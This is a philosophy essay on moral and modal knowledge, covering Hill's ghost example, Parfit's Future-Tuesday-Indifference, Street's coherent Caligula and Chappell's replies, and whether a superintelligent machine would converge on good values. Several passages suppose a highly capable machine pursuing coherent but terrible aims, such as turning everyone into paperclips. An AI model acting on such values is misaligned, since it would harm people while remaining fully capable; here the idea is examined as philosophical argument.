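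Scott Hill, in *From Isolation to Skepticism*, illustrates this problem with a story about ghosts. A community believes that, necessarily, an invisible ghost follows everyone over five feet tall. The ghosts have no effects on anything. Suppose the community happens to be right. Its members can see how tall people are, so they are right about who has a ghost, but they don't seem to *know* that anyone has one, even though their beliefs may be perfectly coherent. Hill challenges realists who think moral facts are inert to find something wrong with the ghost beliefs that isn't also wrong with our moral beliefs.

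The woman at the river doesn't face this challenge, but planning explains only modest modal beliefs like hers, which are the least like moral beliefs. The realist's best example, as in Adelstein's argument about the machine, is the fact about red and green. That fact is secure, but experience doesn't obviously explain how we know that it holds in every possible world.

Science may favour modal and mathematical beliefs in another way. Gilbert Harman observed that scientists use mathematical principles to explain their observations but never seem to need moral ones. Clarke-Doane argues in *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality* that philosophers have misunderstood this contrast because they confuse justifying our beliefs with explaining why those beliefs are reliable. If physics needs numbers, its success gives us a reason to believe in them, but it doesn't explain how our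 beliefs came to match mathematical facts, which have no effects on us.

The same is true of possibility. If nobody could plan without beliefs about what could happen, that is a reason to have such beliefs, but it is not yet an explanation of their accuracy. (Planners also need some idea of what to aim at, though they could perhaps rely on what they want and have no moral beliefs at all.)

### Children and hurried adults

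Psychologists have found that people's untrained judgements of possibility go wrong in fairly regular ways. In *Improbable or Impossible?* (2007), Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey asked 48 children aged 4 to 8 and 16 adults whether extraordinary events could happen in real life. Children of every age agreed with the adults that the impossible events were impossible, but they often said the same of merely improbable events, such as finding an alligator under the bed.

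Preschool children kept making the same mistake in three further experiments that used different versions of the question. Shtulman and Carey concluded that when young children can't imagine how something could happen, they take this as evidence that it couldn't.

Adults can make a related mistake. In three studies reported in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible* (2017), Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman asked adults whether various actions were possible. Some had only about a second and a half to answer, while others had to reflect first. The hurried adults were more likely to say that immoral or irrational acts were impossible.

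These results might suggest that people use a single ability to judge what is possible and what is right. If so, that ability doesn't help modal knowledge here, because people's moral views seem to lead them to deny real possibilities. The hurried adults may also have understood the question differently. When Cleopatra says that Caesar couldn't have left the palace, she means that leaving wasn't worth considering, which can be true even if the doors were open. A person with a second and a half to answer may use "possible" in much the same way.

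Both groups were judging whether particular events or actions could happen, so their answers are weak evidence of whether people can recognise what holds in every possible world. The experiments don't count against modal rationalists either, because rationalists are interested in judgements that no better reasoning would overturn. Reflection helped the adults. The older children may have improved by reasoning better or by learning more about the world, and only the first explanation would support rationalism. Even then, correcting one kind of mistake with a few seconds of thought doesn't show that unlimited thought would correct every kind.

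### If the facts had been different

One way to find out whether a belief is true by luck is to ask what the person would have believed if the facts had been different. If the mug on Scott Hill's desk had not been black, he would not have believed that it was. Hill discusses two tests of this sort. Let Bp mean that someone believes p:

- Sensitivity: if p were false, the person would not believe it (¬p □→ ¬Bp).
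- Safety: if the person were to believe p, it would be true (Bp □→ p). For this, p must be true in all the nearby worlds in which the person believes it.

Both tests are far too easy to pass when p is a necessary truth. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, any statement about what would be the case if a necessary truth were false is automatically true. Suppose that God necessarily exists, and that someone tosses a coin to decide whether to believe it. The coin lands heads, so she believes it. Her belief passes both tests, but she doesn't know that God exists.

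Hill therefore rejects the standard theory and asks us to compare two impossible situations. In the first, torturing babies for fun is not wrong, but everything else is the same, including our beliefs. In the second, it is not wrong and we don't believe it is wrong. If wrongness has no effects, the first situation is more like the actual world. So if this had not been wrong, we would still have believed it was, and our belief fails the sensitivity test.

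The same reasoning works against modal beliefs. Suppose a surface could have been red and green all over, although none ever was. If modal facts have no effects, we would presumably still have thought this impossible. Moral and modal beliefs therefore both pass the test on the standard theory and both fail it on Hill's. This supports the realist's comparison, but only by showing that the two kinds of belief do equally well or badly on each theory.

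Hill thinks his argument extends to all a priori beliefs. Since the argument is itself a priori, he accepts that it defeats itself and that something in it must be wrong, but he still wants to know what.

Clarke-Doane takes a more hopeful view. Even if a truth could not have been different, our belief about it might have been. The woman with the coin could easily have formed a false belief, because the coin could easily have landed tails. We can therefore ask how easily we might have had different moral or mathematical beliefs. Clarke-Doane suggests that evolution may have made our most basic mathematical beliefs inevitable, although he admits this is speculative. Evolution more clearly explains why we can tell that there are two lions nearby than why we have beliefs about the number two.

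If pain is necessarily bad, and evolution made it inevitable that we would think so, then we could not easily have been wrong about it. Street's evolutionary story would then help the realist. It would help less with beliefs that vary between societies, since someone who thinks slavery is wrong might easily have grown up in a society that taught her it was fine.

Evidence can undermine a belief without counting directly against it, as when someone learns that she read a thermometer by coloured light. Clarke-Doane and Baras (2020) argue in *Modal Security* that such evidence must give the believer reason to doubt that her belief is both sensitive and safe. If they are right, realists who learn that moral facts are inert need not give up their moral beliefs unless they also have reason to think those beliefs are insensitive or unsafe.

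Another of Hill's examples is a problem for this approach. Someone arranges that if a coin lands heads, you will form a set of true beliefs about the value of survival, and if it lands tails, you will be destroyed. You could not easily have formed false beliefs instead, since you would have been destroyed if the coin had landed tails. Even so, you seem to have true beliefs only because of a coin toss.

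### Realism without a single right answer

In *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (2024), a summary of his book, Clarke-Doane argues that our mathematical beliefs are no more self-evident or provable than our moral beliefs, and no better supported by observation. Anyone who rejects moral realism because of doubts about how we could know moral facts should therefore reject mathematical realism too. *Intuition and Observation* (2023) adds that scientists nearly always agree about what they observe, while mathematicians openly disagree about what seems true to them.

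But Clarke-Doane thinks morality and mathematics differ in some ways. He distinguishes realism about a subject, which says that there are facts about it independent of us, from objectivity, which requires that only one side in a disagreement can be right. Realism is true of pure geometry, but pure geometry is not objective, because Euclid's geometry and its rivals all describe real mathematical structures.

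Mark Balaguer extends this idea to the whole of mathematics. On his view, every mathematical object that could exist does exist, so any consistent theory is true of some objects. If mathematicians had adopted different but consistent axioms, their beliefs would still have been true, because they would have been about different objects. This would explain why our beliefs match the facts, and even Field agrees that it would solve Benacerraf's problem. The drawback is that questions such as the continuum hypothesis no longer have a single right answer.

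Clarke-Doane's view that there are several equally real kinds of possibility would solve the problem for modal beliefs in the same way. People who seem to disagree about what is possible may each be right about one of these kinds.

This solution doesn't work for decisions. Suppose there are many properties like goodness, and that killing one person to save five is good in one of these ways and bad in another. Someone deciding whether to kill the one person can't settle the matter by noting that both descriptions are correct. In *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation*, Clarke-Doane presents this as a more radical version of Moore's open question argument, on which even the moral facts don't settle what to do. In *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), he says that realism is easy to secure and that the underlying problem is about action rather than truth. He concludes that we need a single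 answer to practical questions precisely because they are not questions about facts.

It is not obvious that making a decision always requires a belief about which option is right. A person can choose between two flavours of ice cream without thinking that either choice is the right one. Perhaps the same is true of a person deciding whether to kill, though very few people would be content to think so.

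Moral realists can deny that there are many equally real kinds of possibility. Chalmers, for instance, thinks there is a single space of worlds, which settles whether there could have been a world without a god. But realists who hold this view cannot use Clarke-Doane's explanation of how modal beliefs come to be reliable. If they instead accept that there are many kinds, they can explain modal knowledge, but the explanation gives them little help with morality. A highly intelligent agent could work out what follows from every coherent system of values, and know which acts are good in each of many senses, and still have to decide what to do.

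## Coherent agents with mistaken moral or modal beliefs

Some coherent systems of values are very strange. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined a man who plans carefully for his own comfort but never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes he minds pain as much as anyone, but beforehand he would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday.

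Parfit imagines a man who chooses a more painful operation on a Tuesday over a less painful one on another day, because he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more and that he will feel the pain. He also knows that Tuesday is just a name on a calendar, and he doesn't think that suffering on Tuesdays is good for him. Parfit calls this attitude Future-Tuesday-Indifference and thinks it is irrational, because the fact that agony will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

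Followers of Hume disagree, since they hold that a desire can be unreasonable only if it rests on a mistaken belief. Parfit answers them with a less bizarre case, a man who cares half as much about anything more than a year away. He would choose three weeks of pain 13 months from now over two weeks of pain 11 months from now. Many people care less about distant pain, but it is hard to see why the twelve-month mark should make such a difference.

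In his 2023 post as Bentham's Bulldog, Matthew Adelstein argued that the Tuesday man would care about all days equally if he were fully rational, and that a superintelligent machine would likewise lose interest in paperclips. A commenter objected that this is circular. Parfit describes a man who has made no mistake that more intelligence could correct, so the example cannot show that more intelligence would change his attitude. Adelstein replied that he expects superintelligent machines to avoid such attitudes for the same reason he expects them to reason well in general. Parfit's example does not support that expectation, though it may be correct.

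### Street's defence of strange agents

Sharon Street thinks that what a person has reason to do depends on that person's own values. If someone's values survive all the scrutiny he can give them, he is not mistaken in holding them, however odd they seem to us. Her hardest case is the ideally coherent Caligula, a perfectly consistent emperor who wants above all to make other people suffer. On her view, he has reason to torture people.

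In a passage quoted in *moral lottery*, she groups him with two agents who have pointless aims, a "grass-counter" and a "hand-clasper". Realists have to say that all three are hopeless at recognising the truth about values.

She also defends the Tuesday man. As Chappell reports in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she thinks he seems irrational only until we imagine him in detail. Suppose his preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he bitterly regrets having booked the operation. It is almost as if a different person took over his body once a week and his earlier self was plotting against them. This version is closest to Parfit's description.

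Suppose instead that the man, whom Street calls Indy, stays indifferent throughout Tuesday. He feels the pain but remains calm, like a monk who has learned to detach himself from the heat of burning coals. If pain hardly bothers him on Tuesdays, Tuesday is a sensible day for his operation.

Chappell replies that Indy does not have the attitude Parfit had in mind. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, Indy could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain, so his preference depends on how pain affects him, not on the day of the week. To test whether he is indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays as such, Chappell imagines a machine that prevents his usual detachment and offers him a choice between intense suffering in it on Tuesday and moderate suffering in it on Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and if he chooses Tuesday,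 he no longer looks reasonable.

This answers the case of Indy, but Street can still say that a man who chose Tuesday would make no mistake by his own standards. Chappell and Street agree that a coherent agent could have the man's preferences, but disagree about whether that agent would be wrong.

Chappell also argues, in *Knowing What Matters*, that Street's view defeats itself:

1. On Street's view, any judgement about what to do that survives scrutiny from a person's own standpoint is true.
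2. An agent who loves pain could judge, after full scrutiny, that he ought to torture people. On her view, he ought to.
3. Many realists judge that they ought not to torture people even if they came to have that agent's values.
4. If the realists' judgement also survives scrutiny, Street's view implies that it is true, which contradicts line 2.

Street accepts that she must therefore show that realism cannot survive scrutiny from anyone's standpoint. William Fitzpatrick pointed out that she could avoid this by applying her view only to judgements about a person's own present circumstances, but then it would not explain what makes judgements about other circumstances true. The argument works if realism is coherent, and Chappell has a good case that it is, but it doesn't help realists persuade Caligula.

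### Parfit's hope for agreement

Parfit wanted to show that real people, unlike imaginary emperors, would mostly agree about what matters. He thought realists needed this because, if we and many others still disagreed deeply after everyone had reasoned as well as possible, we would have to believe that only we could recognise the moral truth. Parfit asked, "How could we be so special?"

Baumann (2018) explains in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination* that the worry is most serious for realists like Parfit who say both that there are moral truths and that people can discover them. Hassan lists Parfit among many philosophers who think that realism would be false if there were moral disagreements that no amount of information or rational discussion could resolve. Sarah McGrath, among others, denies that such disagreements would make realism false.

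*Derek Parfit, On What Matters. Vol. 2. Ch 34, “Agreement”* (2013), a set of notes for a class, lists the conditions under which Parfit expected nearly everyone to have similar beliefs about what matters:

- They know all the relevant facts that are not themselves about values or reasons.
- They use the same concepts.
- They understand the relevant arguments and reflect on them carefully.
- No distorting influence affects them.

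If the last condition counted having the wrong values as a distortion, Parfit's claim would be true by definition. He had warned against this move in 1984, when he discussed philosophers who say that nobody who thinks clearly has irrational desires. If they make this true by refusing to call anyone with such desires a clear thinker, they admit that some desires are irrational. They could instead offer the claim as a prediction, but Parfit said that its truth was "hard to predict". By 2011 he was defending much the same kind of prediction.

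Parfit had many explanations of why people disagree now. They have false beliefs about the facts, or they stand to gain from a moral view, or they do not want to lose face. They may agree that an act is wrong but disagree about why. They may also assume that a question has a precise answer when it doesn't, as may be the case with early abortion. Moral views have differed enormously through history, but Parfit thought that they had grown closer as people challenged and revised them.

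One of Parfit's examples of agreement is that suffering is in itself bad for the person who suffers. Kant seems to deny this, but Parfit thought Kant was using "bad" to mean "morally bad". The class notes suggest that people might agree only because "suffering" already means something like "enduring bad experiences". If so, they agree about what a word means, and Caligula could accept the claim too.

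Parfit also argued that the best versions of Kantianism, consequentialism and contractualism all pick out the same principles, so that their defenders are "climbing the same mountain on different sides". Kantians look for principles that everyone could rationally will, consequentialists for principles that would make things go best, and contractualists for principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

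Baumann replies that even if the theories agree about which acts are wrong, they give incompatible explanations of why those acts are wrong. Rival scientific theories could likewise fit all the same observations, a possibility philosophers of science have used to argue against realism. *Parfit and the Case Study of Case Studies* (Baumann 2025) returns to Parfit's argument as perhaps the most detailed example of this problem in ethics. According to *On What Matters, Volume III*, a review of Parfit's last book, Parfit went on to look for hidden agreement among philosophers who disagree about the nature of morality.

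Even if Parfit's convergence claim is true of people, it does not follow that every sufficiently capable agent would agree with us. He accepted that there could be coherent agents with radically different values. This did not worry him much, because we can have an ability that we might have lacked. His claim therefore gives no reason to think that greater intelligence would improve the values of an agent like Caligula.

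### Knowledge without agreement

Chappell thinks Parfit should have been no more worried by actual disagreement of this kind than by merely possible disagreement. Actual disagreement sometimes matters because it suggests that someone has made a mistake. If two thermometers give different readings, at least one is faulty, but imagining a different reading is no evidence of a fault. Most human disagreements are like this, since the other person's view is some sign of what we would think if we had made no mistake.

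If one logically omniscient agent thinks pain is bad and another thinks it is good, each already knows that neither has made a mistake in reasoning. When they meet, each learns only that someone holds a coherent view they could already have thought of. They could argue forever without either having a reason, by their own standards, to change their view.

Chappell holds that one of these coherent agents may still know that pain is bad. The agent who knows is the one with what he calls a fitting psychology, which responds to things as there is reason to. Such an agent is inclined to infer one fact from another when the second is a reason to believe the first, and it wants whatever is worth wanting for its own sake. Someone who merely parroted "slavery is wrong" would not qualify, because a fitting agent understands why slavery is wrong and can therefore recognise the same wrong in unfamiliar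 cases.

In the third volume of *On What Matters*, Parfit answered with a story about a hypnotist who tosses a coin to decide whether to make us believe that incest between siblings is wrong. If we learned that our belief came about this way, he said, we could no longer justifiably assume that it was true. Chappell replied in *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018) that we should not simply have assumed it was true before we heard about the hypnotist either, and that we should test it against everything else we believe to see whether we can find a good reason for it.

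A reader of that post asked what would happen if something equally unaffected by the truth had produced *all* our beliefs about values, so that we could test them only against each other. Chappell answered with a thought experiment in which lightning strikes a swamp and, by a fluke, creates an exact duplicate of the mathematician Leonhard Euler. Swamp-Euler is lucky to exist, but he is a great mathematician and knows a result when he works through its proof.

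That seems right about Euler. But other mathematicians can check his proofs, while nobody could check a Swamp-Caligula's values in a way he would accept. On Chappell's account, a creature from the swamp can have moral knowledge, but the account doesn't help anyone tell which creature has it. Chappell admits this, and thinks nobody can have a neutral test.

Parfit maintained that merely possible disagreement is a "much weaker challenge" than actual disagreement, and Chappell invited readers to find an argument for this. One reader suggested that moral disagreement among people who reason well is evidence that human beings often start from the wrong values, so each of us may have done so too. Chappell objected that this argument implies that it would not matter if we disagreed with swamp creatures. The reader accepted this implication because the mistakes of swamp creatures are not evidence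 about human beings.

The reader seems to have the stronger argument. How far we should trust our own minds depends partly on how often minds with the same origin go wrong, even if nobody has reasoned badly. This gives people a reason to be less confident, but it does not suggest that more capable agents would agree.

### The counter-inductivist

Coherent agents can be wrong about matters outside ethics too. Chappell's counter-inductivist, who takes each sunrise as evidence that the sun will not rise tomorrow, need not break any rule of logic or probability. Suppose someone deals cards from a shuffled pack of 26 red cards and 26 black ones. The chance that the first card is red is 1/2. If the first 13 cards are all red, the chance that the next one is red falls to 1/3, because only 13 of the remaining 39 are red. The counter-inductivist treats sunrises as if they came from an enormous pack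 of this kind. When his predictions fail, he can take the failures as evidence that his method is about to start working.

He pays attention to evidence and has consistent beliefs, yet hardly anyone would say he knows what will happen tomorrow. Chappell thinks Caligula should trouble us no more than this man does.

The comparison also gives Adelstein some support. A machine that expected every past regularity to fail could not build a bridge, let alone take over the world. People who speak of a superintelligent machine assume that its inductive reasoning is roughly right, although consistency alone does not require this. Intelligence in the ordinary sense therefore already includes more than procedural rationality, and Adelstein can ask why it should not include some moral insight too.

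One answer is that an agent needs sound induction to achieve almost any goal, but can achieve a great deal with terrible values. Caligula, for example, could still build the bridge.

### The web and the new truths

Chappell ended his part in the 2023 exchange by comparing all possible beliefs to a spider's web with many clusters rather than a single centre. Each cluster is a set of beliefs that is as coherent and defensible as it could be. In this picture, everyone starts somewhere in the web, and reasoning leads them along a strand towards a nearby cluster. The cluster that contains the truth has no distinguishing mark that everyone could recognise. Reasoning is still worthwhile because the truth is coherent, but from most starting points an agent would never reach it.

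Adelstein disagreed about what reasoning is. He thinks it lets us grasp deep truths that are new to us, as well as tidy up the beliefs we already have. Someone who at first saw nothing irrational in Future-Tuesday-Indifference might come to see on reflection that it is irrational. He said he believed modal rationalism itself partly because he felt he had grasped it, which he could not have done if he had been much less intelligent.

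People do have experiences like this, as Bealer's student did when a logical equivalence suddenly seemed true. Chappell can accept that reflection produces new convictions, since a person may move a long way along a strand. But Adelstein needs a reason to think that these convictions will tend to be true wherever the agent starts. Caligula, for example, might reflect for a century and come to feel that he understood the value of cruelty more deeply.

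A reader who commented on Adelstein's post raised two other points that make this harder for him. The first was that people who can vividly imagine life as a slave are less likely to support slavery, but only because of the way human beings are made. A cruel person like Caligula would presumably enjoy his cruelty more if he could imagine his victims' suffering better. The reader also suggested that intelligence matters less when a truth is very obvious. Most people can see without being geniuses that it would be bad to turn everyone into paperclips. If a brilliant machine fails to see this, it probably isn't for lack of intelligence, and making it more intelligent may not help.

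### Can a modal mistake be coherent?

Chappell had left open whether modal mistakes are different from moral ones, because false views about what is possible might all be incoherent.

Two hypothetical flawless reasoners, Ada and Ben, both accept the modal logic S5 but disagree about whether a god exists necessarily. Ada believes that every possible world contains an omniscient being (□G). Ben believes that there could have been a world containing only a single particle, and so no omniscient being (◇¬G).

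Ada and Ben are both consistent. Ada can list possible worlds that all contain an omniscient being, and Ben can add a world that contains only his particle. Both lists obey every rule of S5. But □G is true exactly when ◇¬G is false, so if the question has a single answer, either Ada or Ben has a false modal belief, and logic alone doesn't show which of them does.

Two reasoners who disagree about whether the physical facts necessitate the facts about consciousness can likewise both be formally consistent, though at least one of them is wrong. Formal consistency therefore does not rule out every modal error, just as it does not rule out an agent with Caligula's values.

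Chalmers would say that Ada's mistake is deeper than this. If Ben's description of the particle is coherent, she can keep her belief only by denying that every coherent situation is possible. If "possible" just means "coherent" in the relevant sense, this denial is incoherent, like a belief in married bachelors. But if she has a separate concept of possibility, as many theologians seem to, her view may be false without being incoherent.

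The same goes for someone who agrees that zombies are coherent but still thinks they are impossible. If she is wrong, getting better at finding contradictions will not correct her unless it is contradictory to deny that whatever is coherent is possible.

### Two meanings of "a priori"

Whether modal and moral truths are alike here depends on what "a priori" means. In a narrow sense, a truth is a priori if denying it is contradictory, given what the words mean. In a broader sense, a priori knowledge also includes insight into truths that a person could deny without contradiction.

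On the narrow reading, modality and morality may really differ. If being possible is just being coherent, modal truths are about coherence, and a reasoner who never misjudged coherence would know them. No computable agent could do this in every case, as the argument about machines that never halt shows. Moral truths are not about coherence, since Caligula's values are coherent and no realist thinks it follows that they are good. An agent could therefore know everything that is possible and have no idea what is right.

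A defender of the analogy can reply that false moral views may be incoherent. Chappell said only that they don't *seem* incoherent, and until recently the negation of the Riemann hypothesis didn't seem incoherent either. Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau think that some moral claims are true in virtue of our concepts. But if torture is wrong because of what "wrong" means, Caligula can agree that it is wrong, as a fact about our concept, and still ask why he should care about being "wrong" and disagree with us about what to do.

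The defender can also object that the narrow reading leaves out too much of what we know about possibility. Anyone who is sure a superintelligent machine would know that nothing can be red and green all over already credits it with some kind of insight. This seems to be the defender's best reply, and it leads to the broader reading.

On the broader reading, it may be a priori both that nothing can be red and green all over and that agony is bad. In *Responses*, Parfit defends a similar comparison between truths about what matters and logical, mathematical and modal truths. He says that we do not discover any of these truths by observation, and that they do not commit us to a hidden realm of strange objects. Julia Driver objected that it seems arbitrary to say that agony is bad if nobody can explain why. Parfit answered that we may also be unable to explain why two and two *must* make four,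 and that this casts no serious doubt on our belief that they must.

This is a reasonable defence of the claim that people can have moral knowledge. But someone can fail to see a truth that others see without proof, and still make no mistake in reasoning. The Cautious Man follows every proof in arithmetic but will not say that anything is necessary. Parfit's Tuesday man knows all the relevant facts but does not see that the day of the week is irrelevant. Parfit also compared truths about what matters to modal truths.

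The defender might answer that such people are not really intelligent, because real intelligence includes insight. Adelstein comes close to this when he says he expects machines to be rational in general. The case of induction shows that this use of "intelligent" is not arbitrary. But on this definition, engineers could not establish that a machine was intelligent just by watching it prove theorems.

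A better argument is that different kinds of insight tend to occur together. An agent with good judgement about induction, simplicity and colours might be likely to have good judgement about pain too. This is a claim about probability, so it could be true even though a coherent Caligula is possible. Chappell's evidence against it is that plenty of clever philosophers hold badly mistaken views, but he does not say how many, and such views might be less common among them than among people who reason poorly. Carlsmith's point that ethics provides no feedback is a more serious difficulty.

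The defender also cannot switch between the two readings while arguing about the machine. The narrow reading makes it plausible that a superb reasoner would know the modal facts, or at least those it had the time and means to work out. The broader reading makes it plausible that people know moral facts the way they know some modal ones. But knowing those modal facts takes insight, and a machine could be a superb reasoner without it.
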